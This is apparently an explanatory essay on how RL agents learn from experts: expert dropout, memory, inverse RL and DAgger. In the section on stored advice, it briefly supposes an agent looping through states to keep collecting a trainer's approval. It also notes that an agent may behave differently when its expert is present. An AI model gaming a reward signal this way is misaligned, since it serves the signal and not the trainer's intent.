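But all of these new environments contained an expert, so high scores in them are no evidence that the agents could have managed alone. In the run that Ndousse and colleagues tracked, the agent got better at the four-goal game with experts over the same period that it stopped exploring by itself. Testing it only with experts present would have shown steady improvement and missed the loss of exploration.

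## Agents that remember what the expert showed

Hiding the expert partway through an episode rewards an agent for remembering the demonstration, because by then it has usually seen some of the order and can keep earning points if it remembers what it saw. Whole episodes without an expert instead teach the agent to find things out for itself, since it has no demonstration to remember. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained their agents by hiding the expert mid-episode, a technique they called expert dropout. Borsa and colleagues and Ndousse and colleagues had also removed experts during training, but from one episode to the next, and their agents did not learn to repeat a demonstration after the demonstrator had left.

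### How expert dropout works

At each step of an episode, the software either shows or hides the expert. The agent's laser rays don't detect a hidden expert, but the spheres, the terrain and the rewarded order stay the same. Half dropout shows the expert for the first 900 steps of an 1,800-step episode and hides it for the rest, while full dropout hides it throughout. The three agent scores in the CT metric come from half dropout, full dropout and episodes in which the expert never disappears.

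Bhoopchand and colleagues trained with probabilistic dropout, in which the expert switches between visible and hidden with probability p at each step. A stretch in either state therefore lasts 1/p steps on average. Their main agent started at p = 20/1800, which gives about 20 switches per episode and stretches of about 90 steps. Training could later vary p between 2/1800 and 40/1800, which gives average stretches of 900 down to 45 steps. Because the switches are random, the agent can't predict when the expert will leave or for how long.

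If the expert is visible for only half of an episode, a perfect follower with no memory gets about half the expert's score, while an agent that picks up the order early and keeps to it gets nearly all of it. Both agents score the same if the expert never disappears, so training does not favour the one with memory. The same gap in the objective let solo skill decay in Goal Cycle. Dropout closes it by making part of every typical episode depend on what the agent retained.

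Short absences probably help the agent learn to remember what the expert showed. Training adjusts the network over sequences of 800 steps, so it can reinforce storing a detail only if the detail proves useful within that span. When absences last about 90 steps, the agent has many chances in an episode to use what it stored.

An agent also earns more reward if it remembers even part of the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues had an expert bot repeat incomplete cycles and recorded its average score. In a four-sphere game, it scored 8.6 when it visited only three spheres and 20.4 when it visited all four. In a five-sphere game, it scored 8.3 with three, 12.6 with four and 23.5 with all five. Each additional sphere an agent remembers therefore brings more reward, so training can improve its memory gradually.

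*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* supports dropout by citing Galef's 1988 condition that something other than the leader must take over control of a copied behaviour. While the expert is visible, an agent can reach the right sphere either by heading for the other avatar or by recalling which sphere comes next. Both methods earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour recall, the one that would still work after the expert disappears. The agent then has only the spheres, the terrain and its own memory to guide it.

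### The rest of the recipe

Bhoopchand and colleagues named their best agent MEDAL-ADR after its ingredients: memory, an expert, dropout, the attention loss and automatic domain randomisation.

The memory is an LSTM with 512 units. Its output feeds the three parts of the network that choose actions, estimate future reward and predict the expert's position for the attention loss. The team also tried having the network predict the expert's position at earlier steps, which they thought might strengthen its memory, and at later steps, but predicting the current position worked best. The attention loss is switched off while the expert is hidden, so it never rewards the network for remembering where the expert used to be. The incentive to remember the order therefore comes from the ordinary reward under dropout.

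Automatic domain randomisation increases the variety of training tasks as the agent improves. Without variety, an agent could memorise one good route and would not need an expert. Training begins with a narrow range for each of seven parameters: the size of the world, the density of low and of tall obstacles, the height and spacing of the bumps in the ground, the speed of the expert bot and the dropout probability p. The agent's CT determines when each range widens or narrows, so the worlds become harder to cross and the expert less dependable only as fast as the agent can keep up.

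Training ran for more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, equivalent to more than 650,000 episodes. For roughly the first 100 hours, the agent was still learning to follow and remember in small, simple worlds. When the ranges began to widen, its scores on held-out test tasks dipped, then recovered at around 150 hours.

### Four phases of training

The agent that eventually outscored its bot in the simple four-sphere game had memory, dropout and the attention loss, but no widening. Bhoopchand and colleagues divide one representative run into four phases.

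In the first phase, the agent explored and its score improved little. In the second, CT rose to about 0.75, the value for pure following. In the third, CT approached 1 as the agent began to remember the order and use it while the bot was hidden. In the fourth, CT fell back towards 0 because the agent no longer needed the bot, while its score kept rising.

Each step earns the agent a little more than the one before. Following the expert bot earns points only while the bot is in view, and remembering what it showed lets the agent keep earning them while the bot is away. Trying different orders lets the agent start scoring even if the bot vanishes before completing a circuit. It also frees the agent from the bot's pace and slightly wasteful routes.

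The agent that Ndousse and colleagues tracked in Goal Cycle developed in the opposite order. It explored first, then came to rely on experts and lost its ability to manage alone. The experts in that run never left during training, so a better solo method brought no extra reward, whereas the agent in GoalCycle3D was still rewarded for whatever worked without a guide while the expert was hidden. The two experiments also differ in their penalties, physics and learning algorithms, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. It does show that an agent can follow an expert either before or after it becomes independent.

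Learning from an expert first may be necessary in this game. A plain reinforcement learning agent with a memory but no expert never scored, and Bhoopchand and colleagues did not see agents test different orders of spheres unless they had first learned from an expert. An agent that can already complete a circuit by following has been rewarded for a correct order and reaches spheres often enough to learn what a penalty means, while a beginner that avoids every sphere has no chance to learn about either.

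### Why wider variety holds off independence

Bhoopchand and colleagues wanted their main agent to stop at the third phase. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that this requires following and remembering to remain more rewarding than working alone, so the expert must keep an advantage in information. The preprint gives expediency as the reason for avoiding the fourth phase. The team wanted to study transmission and left it to future work to make such an agent independent through further training.

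In the run that varied only world size, the upper limit rose by one metre whenever CT at the limit passed 0.8, until it reached 37 metres. By then the agent was practising in worlds with more than five times the area of those it started in.

However, independence can still be a good strategy in larger worlds. With four spheres, one mistake is still enough to identify the right circuit. Longer walks reduce the number of spheres an agent can visit, so a mistake takes a bigger share of its score. But even if an episode allowed only eight visits, an agent that experimented perfectly would average about 6.7 points out of 8. It seems more likely that the new worlds delayed the agent's discovery that it could do without the bot, because it was busy learning to follow and remember over longer distances.

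If so, it matters when the tasks are widened. The procedure narrows a range when CT falls too low, and an agent that has become independent has a low CT. Narrowing would then give it easier tasks, which it could also solve alone. Widening the tasks early can keep an agent in the third phase, but the procedure has no obvious way to bring it back once it has left. Independence was also harder for the main agent because it trained on games with five spheres, which have twelve possible circuits.

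### Removing one ingredient at a time

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained versions of the agent that each lacked one ingredient, with ten seeds per version, to find out which ingredients mattered. Most of these comparisons used five spheres in small worlds with hardly any obstacles, where even an agent trained without the widening procedure could learn.

Agents without memory, whose LSTM was replaced with a network of equal size that treats each moment separately, scored zero, as did the agents with no expert or no attention loss. Following a visible avatar would seem to need little memory and should have earned something, so these agents failed to follow competently as well as to remember. One possible reason is that an agent without memory can't connect a reward with the path it took behind the expert, or tell which sphere it has just left.

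Agents trained without dropout still learned to follow the expert competently. They scored higher early in training than agents trained with dropout, because their expert was always present. But they ended with a lower CT, both in training and on held-out five-sphere tasks, and couldn't solve the task once the expert was gone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* points out that the best possible policy in a world with an expert can't be worse than the best policy without one, since an agent is free to ignore the expert. But this guarantees little about the policy that training finds, as the agents trained without dropout show.

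The widening procedure made a difference in large worlds with obstacles. Agents that faced the hardest settings from the start hardly learned. Agents trained on tasks drawn at random from the full range of difficulty reached about half the CT of MEDAL-ADR. The order of the tasks therefore mattered as well as their variety.

Bhoopchand and colleagues don't expect every training component needed in GoalCycle3D to be needed everywhere. The attention loss might be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a stronger learning algorithm. They consider expert dropout harder to replace, because agents trained with an expert who was always present failed to develop recall even in a simple grid world.

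### How long the memory lasts

The most direct test of recall ran for ten consecutive periods of 900 steps, with a guide present only in the first. Each task had four spheres, and their order, the world and the agent's memory carried over from one period to the next. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several periods after the guide left, whereas an agent trained without dropout could not do so even for the first. The pattern held for both scripted guides and recorded human ones.

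Training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps, so the agent kept using a demonstration for longer than any episode it had experienced. It may not have to remember the original demonstration for all that time, because each time it goes round the spheres correctly, seeing its own circuit and collecting the rewards could refresh its memory of the order. Bhoopchand and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain how a network trained on 800-step sequences can keep following the correct order for thousands of steps.

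The agent was probably not rediscovering the order after each lapse, because it couldn't solve the task in an episode where the bot never appeared. The comparison with the other agent doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because MEDAL-ADR had both dropout and the widening procedure, and the other agent had neither. The experiment with ten seeds, in which only dropout differed, is better evidence that dropout is responsible.

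### A recorded human as the guide

On held-out tasks with four spheres in an empty world, MEDAL-ADR reached a CT of 0.85. Quite different agents could get this score. If the agent never outscored its guide and earned nothing alone, 0.85 could mean perfect following with recall at 40% of the guide's rate, or perfect recall with following at 80%. If the agent never outscored its guide, its solo score was at most 15% of the guide's, because a higher one would have pushed CT below 0.85.

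The guide in these tasks was the recorded team member, who had played with a first-person camera view and a keyboard. The player moved visibly differently from a bot, taking a few seconds to get oriented and not following exactly the same path on each lap, but always headed for a goal and played near-optimally. MEDAL-ADR had trained only with bots, so it had to follow a style of movement it had never encountered.

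However, the agent was following a recording, so no person was there to wait when it fell behind, go back for it or correct its mistakes. The result therefore concerns human movement as a source of cues, and is little evidence of how well the agent would follow a person who could respond to it.

It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test worlds were. The journal article gives the sides of the empty test worlds as 20 metres, a size the agent had met in training, but Bhoopchand and colleagues state in their supplement that all the test worlds were larger than any it had trained in. Their best agents had certainly never trained with four spheres, yet the agent did better with four than with five, the number it had practised with. A shorter cycle is easier to see in full and to remember, and this evidently outweighed the lack of practice.

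### Which demonstration, and in which worlds

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent's direction around the spheres perfectly matched the expert bot's over 1,000 trials, in pairs of episodes where the bot showed opposite directions. The match held both while the expert was present and after it had left, so the agent had remembered at least the direction.

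Bhoopchand and colleagues then varied the worlds, with a bot present for the first half of each episode. The agent followed the bot and remembered what it had shown across most of the range they tried, including settings up to 20% beyond those in training. Its scores declined gradually as worlds became larger, bumpier or more crowded. When the terrain and the obstacles were both well outside the training range, the normalised score fell below 1. In their preprint, the researchers interpret this as near-perfect following with no recall.

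Increasing the size of the world hurt the agent's performance most. In a larger world the expert takes longer to complete a circuit, so the agent has to remember the start of the demonstration for longer before it sees the end. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* suggests that agents in larger worlds would probably need more training, a larger memory and longer training sequences.

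The agent's recall also depended on the shape of the route. Bhoopchand and colleagues count how many times the path between the spheres crosses itself, and routes with more crossings tend to be longer. In flat, empty worlds, the agent remembered five-sphere routes perfectly, however many crossings they had. It also remembered four-sphere routes and six-sphere routes with no crossings. On six-sphere routes with many crossings, it still followed the expert perfectly but remembered the route poorly.

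This pattern may be a clue to what the agent stores. A route without crossings is a simple loop, so an agent could reproduce much of it by remembering which way round to go and heading for the next sphere. This shortcut would not work on a tangled route. Success with six spheres in a loop is therefore weaker evidence of memory for a longer list than it first appears. The five-sphere results are stronger evidence of memory because they include tangled routes, but the agent also trained with five spheres.

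### Neurons that register the expert's presence

An agent has to detect that the expert has gone if it is to switch from following to recall at the right moment. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory carried this information. They ran the trained agent for 200 episodes, hiding the expert at random times, and recorded the values of the memory's 512 neurons at each step along with whether the expert was present. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the expert's presence from those values. The classifier also learned how much weight to give each neuron, and a handful of neurons received more than 90% of the total weight.

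The activity of these "social neurons" changes sharply when the expert disappears. A chart in DeepMind's summary of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows one that averages about 0 while the expert is present and jumps to about 0.15 when the expert leaves. When the team replaced every other neuron's value with random numbers, the classifier could still detect the expert reliably. Results were consistent over ten runs. In agents trained without the attention loss, the classifier did poorly and no neuron stood out, although the expert had been just as visible to their sensors.

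The attention loss partly explains why such neurons exist, since a network that must output the expert's position will tend to encode whether an expert is present. Their existence doesn't prove that the agent acts on them. The random values went into the classifier after the episodes had ended, so they could not affect the agent's behaviour. A stronger test would be to hold a social neuron at its "expert present" value after the expert had left and see whether the agent began searching for someone to follow.

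But the finding does show that a trained network can carry a clear internal signal for whether its expert is present. A policy with access to that signal can behave one way when the expert is present and quite differently when the expert is absent. The two behaviours may work well together, as following and recall do in MEDAL-ADR, but the signal doesn't ensure that they will. An experimenter who only observes the agent with its expert will see only one of them.

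Another neuron may depend on the expert in a subtler way. It becomes active whenever the agent enters a sphere, with or without an expert, and Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that it reflects an expectation of reward. When the agent is alone and incurs a penalty, the burst of activity is weaker. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows an episode with an error-prone expert in which penalties did not weaken the burst while the expert was present. If this pattern is general, the expert's presence changes how the agent responds internally to its own mistakes, but the evidence so far is a few example episodes.

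### Storing advice explicitly

MEDAL-ADR meets Galef's condition only within an episode. The software resets the agent's memory at the start of each episode, so an agent that has just completed dozens of correct visits is again unable to do the task until an expert appears. This suits a game in which the order changes every time, but a person who has taught a robot a job would not want to teach it the same job again the next day.

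In interactive reinforcement learning, a trainer (a person or a program) recommends actions to an agent, or judges the actions it has taken, while the agent is learning from reward. Most such systems use each piece of advice once and discard it, so the trainer has to keep watching and repeat the advice whenever the same situation returns. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that instead stores each piece of advice with the conditions under which it was given. When those conditions recur, the agent applies the advice again without the trainer.

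The simplest store is a table that pairs individual states with recommended actions. A second version accepts rules that cover many states at once, such as turning right if there is an obstacle on the left. When rules conflict, the system shows the trainer the current state beside the earlier one that prompted the existing rule, and the trainer names the difference that justifies a new exception. In experiments, stored advice substantially improved the agent's performance with fewer interactions. Rules worked about as well as state-by-state advice and required far fewer interactions still.

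The choice of conditions determines how widely the advice applies. In the sphere game, a table of which way to walk from each spot would become useless if the spheres moved, but a rule to visit the yellow sphere after the green one would still apply. Anyone can read a table or a list of rules, but nobody yet knows which of the two MEDAL-ADR's memory resembles.

Permanent storage also preserves mistakes. A trainer may misunderstand the situation or react too late, and an agent that always follows a stored recommendation never tries the alternatives that would reveal the error. Storing judgements adds another risk, because an agent that receives the trainer's approval again every time it returns to a state may learn to move in a loop to collect it.

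Bignold and colleagues deal with both problems by gradually reducing the probability that the agent uses stored advice. At each decision, the agent explores at random, uses the advice or takes the action it currently rates best. If the probability of using the advice started at 0.8 and shrank by 5% after each episode, for instance, it would drop below 0.1 after 41 episodes. By then the agent should have absorbed whatever was useful into its own policy, including good actions it first tried only because the trainer recommended them.

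Fading works only if the agent keeps learning in the meantime, because advice that disappears before the agent has learned from it is lost. MEDAL-ADR couldn't use the method in that form, since its weights are fixed after training and it can rely only on its memory of the demonstration. It also has no built-in schedule for trusting that memory less. It could only have learned to abandon a remembered order during training, and its experts there almost never gave it a reason to.

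## Copying actions, values or goals

An agent that only watches an expert has to work out for itself what to keep, whereas a trainer who gives explicit advice can decide how the agent stores it. Suppose a new employee follows a colleague from the station to the office every morning for two weeks, and then the colleague goes on holiday. If she watched only his back, she remembers nothing of the route and must find the way alone. If she memorised his turns, she will arrive as long as every street stays open. She may instead have learned to prefer certain streets at certain corners without knowing where they lead. If she built a mental map of the area, she can plan a detour. If she learned only that he was heading for the office, she can look for it even from a different station, but she will have to find the route herself.

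Reinforcement learning has a counterpart for each of these. An agent copies an action when the expert's behaviour directly changes what it does next, which need not have a lasting effect on the agent. It copies a value when it sees the expert take action a in state s and raises Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward that will follow. It learns a model when it records which state each action leads to, which it can do from its own steps while following the expert. It copies a goal when it infers the expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Psychologists draw a similar distinction for people. In *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman contrast policy imitation, which focuses on the other person's behaviour, with goal emulation, in which the observer tries to infer what the other person wants and believes.

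### Six learners in a maze

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler and colleagues compared agents that copy actions, agents that copy values and agents that learn models. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three experiments. Each simulation uses a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, assembled from four walled quadrants in random positions. Each quadrant has one reward site, worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points, plus or minus some noise, with each value used once. An agent loses a point for every step that finds no reward. An episode starts on one of the four central squares and ends when the agent finds a positive reward or has taken 40 actions. The learner has 20 episodes in the same maze. An expert, a program that has already practised in that maze for 120 episodes, is present for the first 10 and absent for the last 10.

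Half of the learners are model-free. They use Q-learning, which updates the value of an action after the agent takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the square the agent reaches, R is the reward, and α is the learning rate. The other half are model-based, so they also record where each action led. After each move, they replay a random number of remembered steps and update Q from those too. Both kinds come in three versions: a solo learner, a follower and a value-shaper.

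The follower uses a rule that Keßler and colleagues call decision biasing:

π(a|s) = (1 − ω) · π_own(a|s) + ω · π_social(a|s)

The policy π_own depends on the learner's own values, while π_social always picks the step that brings the learner closest to where it last saw the expert. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The rule itself does not change Q, so the expert affects the learner's values only by changing where the learner walks.

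The value-shaper instead adds a bonus κ to its own estimate whenever it sees the expert take action a_E in state s_E:

Q(s_E, a_E) ← Q(s_E, a_E) + κ

The table summarises the results. In the last two columns, the expert's departure coincides with a change in the task.

| Learner | Expert present | Expert gone | Expert gone, rewards swapped | Expert gone, start shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, model-free | Lowest scores | Above the model-free follower | No initial drop | Little change |
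| Solo, model-based | Best solo learner | Below the other three social learners | Drops, then recovers | Little change |
| Follower, model-free | Above both solo learners | Falls below both solo learners | Largest drop | Collapses |
| Follower, model-based | Above both solo learners | Level with the value-shapers | Drops, then recovers | No dip |
| Value-shaper, model-free | Highest scores | Stays high | Drops at first | Small dip, quick recovery |
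| Value-shaper, model-based | Highest scores | Stays high | Drops, then recovers to the best scores | Small dip, quick recovery |

### Where each learner gathered its experience

The model-free follower did worse than a learner that had never had an expert. Keßler and colleagues think followers probably kept so close to the expert's routes that they explored little of the maze, which left the model-free follower with poorly developed values.

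Q-learning is slow even along a route the agent knows. If a reward lies eight steps away, the first walk there raises the value of only the last step, the second walk also raises the value of the step before it, and the first step's value rises only on the eighth walk. The follower makes at most ten such walks, from varying starting squares. It also loses a point for each step. If values start at zero, steps the follower has already taken behind the expert can therefore have lower values than steps it has never tried, and once alone it will leave the route to try them. The solo learner did much of this searching in the first ten episodes, but the follower has yet to do it.

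The bonuses stayed in the value-shaper's table of values, so the expert's route remained attractive after the expert had gone. But each time the learner takes a step itself, the update moves that step's value towards what the learner's own experience supports. If nothing else changes, (1 − α)ⁿ of an unjustified bonus remains after n updates, which is about a third after ten updates with α = 0.1. The learner's own rewards replace the bonus if the route is good, and the learner eventually tries something else if it is bad.

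The model-based follower walked behind the expert like the model-free one, but it also recorded where each step led. By replaying those steps, it could use a reward to update the values along a whole route without walking it again. It performed worse than the value-shapers while the expert was present but caught up with them afterwards. Its model of the maze also came to match the expert's more closely than the solo learner's did, especially near the rewards, because it had gathered its experience in the same places as the expert. It had no access to the expert's model and did not try to infer it.

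The researchers tuned the social and solo learners differently, which complicates the comparison. They set most of the social learners' parameters to maximise reward in the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the solo learners on all twenty. Tuning therefore never tested the model-free follower's own policy without the expert, and this may explain part of its collapse. The other social learners had the same disadvantage, so their lead over the solo learners is more convincing.

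At first, the tuning also chose the social learners' learning rates. It repeatedly chose low rates, which suppressed individual learning and led to poor scores without the expert, so Keßler and colleagues used the solo learners' rates instead. As with training in Goal Cycle, no solo episodes counted towards the tuning objective.

### Swapped rewards and new starting points

In the second experiment, two of the four reward sites swapped values when the expert left. A well-practised expert presumably heads for the 75-point site, and half of the possible swaps don't change that site's value, so the expert's old route often remained the best one. Performance still dropped at first for every learner except the solo model-free one, but all the model-based learners recovered.

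Most learners also had a gap in their knowledge because they settled on one of two equally good approaches to a site and did not update the values of the other. The model-free follower and model-free solo learner explored more and knew the surroundings better, but more often settled for a poorer reward.

The third experiment moved the starting squares one tile towards the corners. This is a small change, since a learner soon reaches familiar squares. Both model-based social learners kept their lead over the solo learners. The model-free follower's performance collapsed again, but it had already collapsed when the expert's absence was the only change, so the new starting squares may have contributed little.

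Neither experiment moved the walls, a change that would have made the learners' models partly wrong. Keßler and colleagues propose testing this in future work, along with adding a learner that infers the expert's goal.

### What people seem to store

Human copying looks more like value-shaping (valuing an option more after seeing someone choose it) than following, at least in simple choices. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which led to a win more often. Between their own choices, participants saw what another player chose but not whether that player won. A computer generated the other player's choices, though participants believed they were watching a fellow participant.

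The researchers compared several models of how these demonstrations might affect a person. In decision biasing, a demonstration only tilts the next choice. In value shaping, it changes the person's own estimate:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α_i[1 − Q(d)]

Here d is the option the other player chose and α_i is an imitation learning rate. The person updates as if choosing d had just earned them a point. In a third model, the person infers the other player's values and uses those values when choosing.

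When participants made two choices after a demonstration, decision biasing predicted that they would imitate less on the second choice than on the first, which did not match their behaviour. Value shaping and inference both allowed the demonstration to have a lasting influence. Value shaping fitted the choices best overall in experiments with 24 and 44 people when the other player chose well, and again in a separate data set of 302 people.

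"Lasting" here means over the next couple of choices, a much shorter time than a prolonged absence. Each trial was a single choice, so the experiments cannot show whether an option's value had risen or participants had stored a tendency to pick it. Najar and colleagues add that their participants could also learn from their own wins and losses. With demonstrations alone, people might have to infer the goal.

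### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. An IRL learner can then use the reward function it finds to work out its own behaviour in new conditions.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with cloning, which ties a policy to the dynamics of its training environment, meaning where the agent starts and where each action leads. They measure how badly an inferred reward r transfers to dynamics P by how much it costs the learner:

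SubOpt(r, P) = V_P(π_E) − V_P(π_r)

π_E is the best policy under P for the expert's true reward, and π_r is the best policy for the inferred one. V_P scores both by the true reward.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a learner can infer the wrong one. A colleague who turns left outside the station may want to reach the office, but a reward for turning left would explain his route equally well. A learner that inferred the second reward would turn left even at a station where the office is to the right, because it would have mistaken the action for the goal.

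*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. It considers training data that would look the same whether the reward was attached to an action or to its usual result. For any true reward, there is then another that fits the data equally well but gives any values we choose to the actions whose results differ in the new environment.

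Potential shaping creates a subtler ambiguity. It assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends. If Φ is zero at the finish, every path from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

The cancelling can fail in a new environment. Suppose the learner has recorded the altered reward for each action, averaged over the results that action used to have. If the old dynamics T₁ give way to T₂, the recorded reward contains an error of

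γ Σ [T₁(s′|s, a) − T₂(s′|s, a)] Φ(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The error is zero if the action still has the same results, but otherwise it can be large enough to make a bad action look best.

Villin and colleagues show that some features of the reward have no effect on the best behaviour under given dynamics, so no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can reveal them. The learner has to see the expert act under different conditions. The office worker's colleague, for example, would reveal his goal by turning right at the second station. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough for the inferred reward to transfer to any other dynamics, while a single set can support transfer only to small changes.

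Since an expert's time is expensive, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the conditions for each demonstration. It first goes through all the available conditions, then selects the one likely to reduce its remaining uncertainty most. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The guarantees assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known degree of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) takes a more cautious approach by describing all the rewards that fit the data, rather than adding assumptions until only one fits. Users can then judge whether the ambiguity matters for their purpose.

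Inferring the expert's goal helps a learner when the route changes but the destination doesn't. It would help less in the maze with swapped rewards, because a learner that had correctly inferred where the expert found 75 points would now have the wrong location. The learner also still has to work out how to reach the goal.

An experiment with 1,093 people suggests this work can be an obstacle. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), participants chose baits in a fishing game and left written advice for the next generation. There were 12 groups and six generations, and the better a player's choices, the more likely their message was to reach later players. In half the groups, each bait kept catching the same fish. In the others, the pairings reversed between generations, but the same fish remained valuable.

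By the last generation, 95.5% of messages in the stable groups mentioned a bait and only 23.6% a fish. In the changing groups, 78.7% mentioned a fish, so advice about the goal had become much more common. But 79.8% also mentioned a bait, mostly to explain which fish it caught, so the next reader often got the right goal along with outdated information about the baits. Choices improved over the generations in the stable groups but showed no clear improvement in the changing ones.

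### Moving the spheres as the expert leaves

It is still unclear whether MEDAL-ADR stores a path or an order of colours, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the spheres stay where they are. Bhoopchand and colleagues proposed a test that would distinguish the two, in which the spheres move as the expert leaves but their order stays the same, but they did not run it.

A single correct entry after the move would be weak evidence that the agent had remembered the order, since with four spheres a guess among the other three is right one time in three. A complete circuit in the demonstrated direction would be much better evidence, because an agent that guessed without revisiting a sphere would manage it on its first attempt one time in six with four spheres and one time in 24 with five. The test would need many layouts, because an agent that always went round clockwise would be right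 in some of them by chance.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the spheres never moved during a training episode and a sudden move might confuse even an agent that remembered the order. As a control, the experimenter could move the spheres while the expert was still there. If the agent followed the expert around the new layout and still remembered the order afterwards, the move alone would not explain its failure when the expert left just as the spheres moved.

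The agent's laser rays cannot detect the edge of the world, according to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, so in a flat, empty world the spheres are almost the only landmarks. The agent would find it hard to remember fixed places there without reference to the spheres. But it could still have stored something like "turn right after the yellow sphere", which would fail once the spheres moved.

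Training gave the agent no reason to remember the order of the spheres rather than the path, because both always earned the same reward. IRL has a similar ambiguity, and the remedy is similar too. If the spheres sometimes moved while the expert was absent during training, an agent that remembered the order would earn more reward than one that remembered the path. Bhoopchand and colleagues hope for a kitchen robot that adapts when someone moves the spoons, and that robot would probably need training in which the spoons are sometimes moved.

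## Learning from recorded demonstrations

A policy trained by behavioural cloning acts without its expert from the start, so its performance depends on how much of the expert's help the recordings preserved. An agent with a live expert can look for the expert and rejoin it after a wrong turn. Recordings show only where the expert went, and a good expert seldom goes wrong, so they may contain few examples of recovery. A live expert also acts on what it knows about the current episode, such as the order of the spheres, while recordings reflect what it knew about earlier episodes.

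### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy cloned from a racing driver steers wrongly once in every hundred steps. The mistake takes the car closer to the edge of the track than the driver ever went. The recordings contain no examples of steering from there, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car further out. This is an example of distribution shift, because the policy was trained on the states the driver visited but has to act in the states its own actions lead to.

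The possible damage from a clone's mistakes depends on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, and the clone errs 1% of the time in the states the expert visits. If the clone could recover from every mistake at once, its total loss would average 0.01 × 100 = 1. If its first mistake leads to a loss of 1 at that step and every later one, and each step carries the same 1% risk of that mistake, its total loss averages about 37.

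It can do even worse, because ε is an average over the episode. A clone that always gets the first step wrong, but would get the other 99 right in the expert's states, also has an error rate of 0.01. If it can't recover from that first step, it loses all 100. In general, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode can be as high as εH, and a mistake can cost as many as H steps, so the expected extra cost can reach

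εH × H = εH²

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved this bound, which was the starting point for *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). With an error rate ε = 0.01 and a task length H = 100, the bound is 100, which is also the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is proportional to the error rate and to the square of the task length, so doubling the length quadruples it.

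Ross and colleagues then showed that a learner with a low average error rate ε in the states it reaches itself adds at most uεH to the expert's total cost over H steps. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from having the expert take over one step later each time, until the learner is doing the whole task. Each of the H delays raises the cost only if the learner gets the extra step wrong, which happens with probability ε on average, and then by at most u.

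With u = 1, the bound for the same example is 1 instead of 100, and with u = 5 it is 5. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as H and the bound is again εH². The bound therefore improves only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes, for instance by returning within a few steps to roughly where it would have been without them. An expert can steer a car back when it drifts towards the edge of the track, but probably can't recover once a robot has fallen down the stairs.

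### Bringing the expert back for training

To get a low error rate in the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
3. For each state the learner reached, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
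4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3 the expert corrects the learner without taking control. If the learner steers towards the edge, the car goes there, and the data set gains an example of how to steer back. In a variant of the algorithm, the expert controls some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data set with situations that a better one would never meet.

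DAgger prepares an agent to act without the expert, but the expert has to return during training. Ndousse and colleagues also made their agent act alone, in solo episodes they added to Goal Cycle, but that agent could learn from its mistakes through the reward. A cloned policy has no reward to learn from, so someone has to supply the actions it should have taken.

The comparison between 100 and 1 also assumes that the learner reaches the same 1% error rate either way. DAgger's error rate covers every state that the successive learners visited, and a simple policy may fit this wider range less accurately than the expert's narrow path.

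Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human expert. The learner steered using a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a shrunken image of the screen. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra human laps did not improve the policy cloned from them, because most of the laps were very similar and did not help it learn to recover. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. An earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

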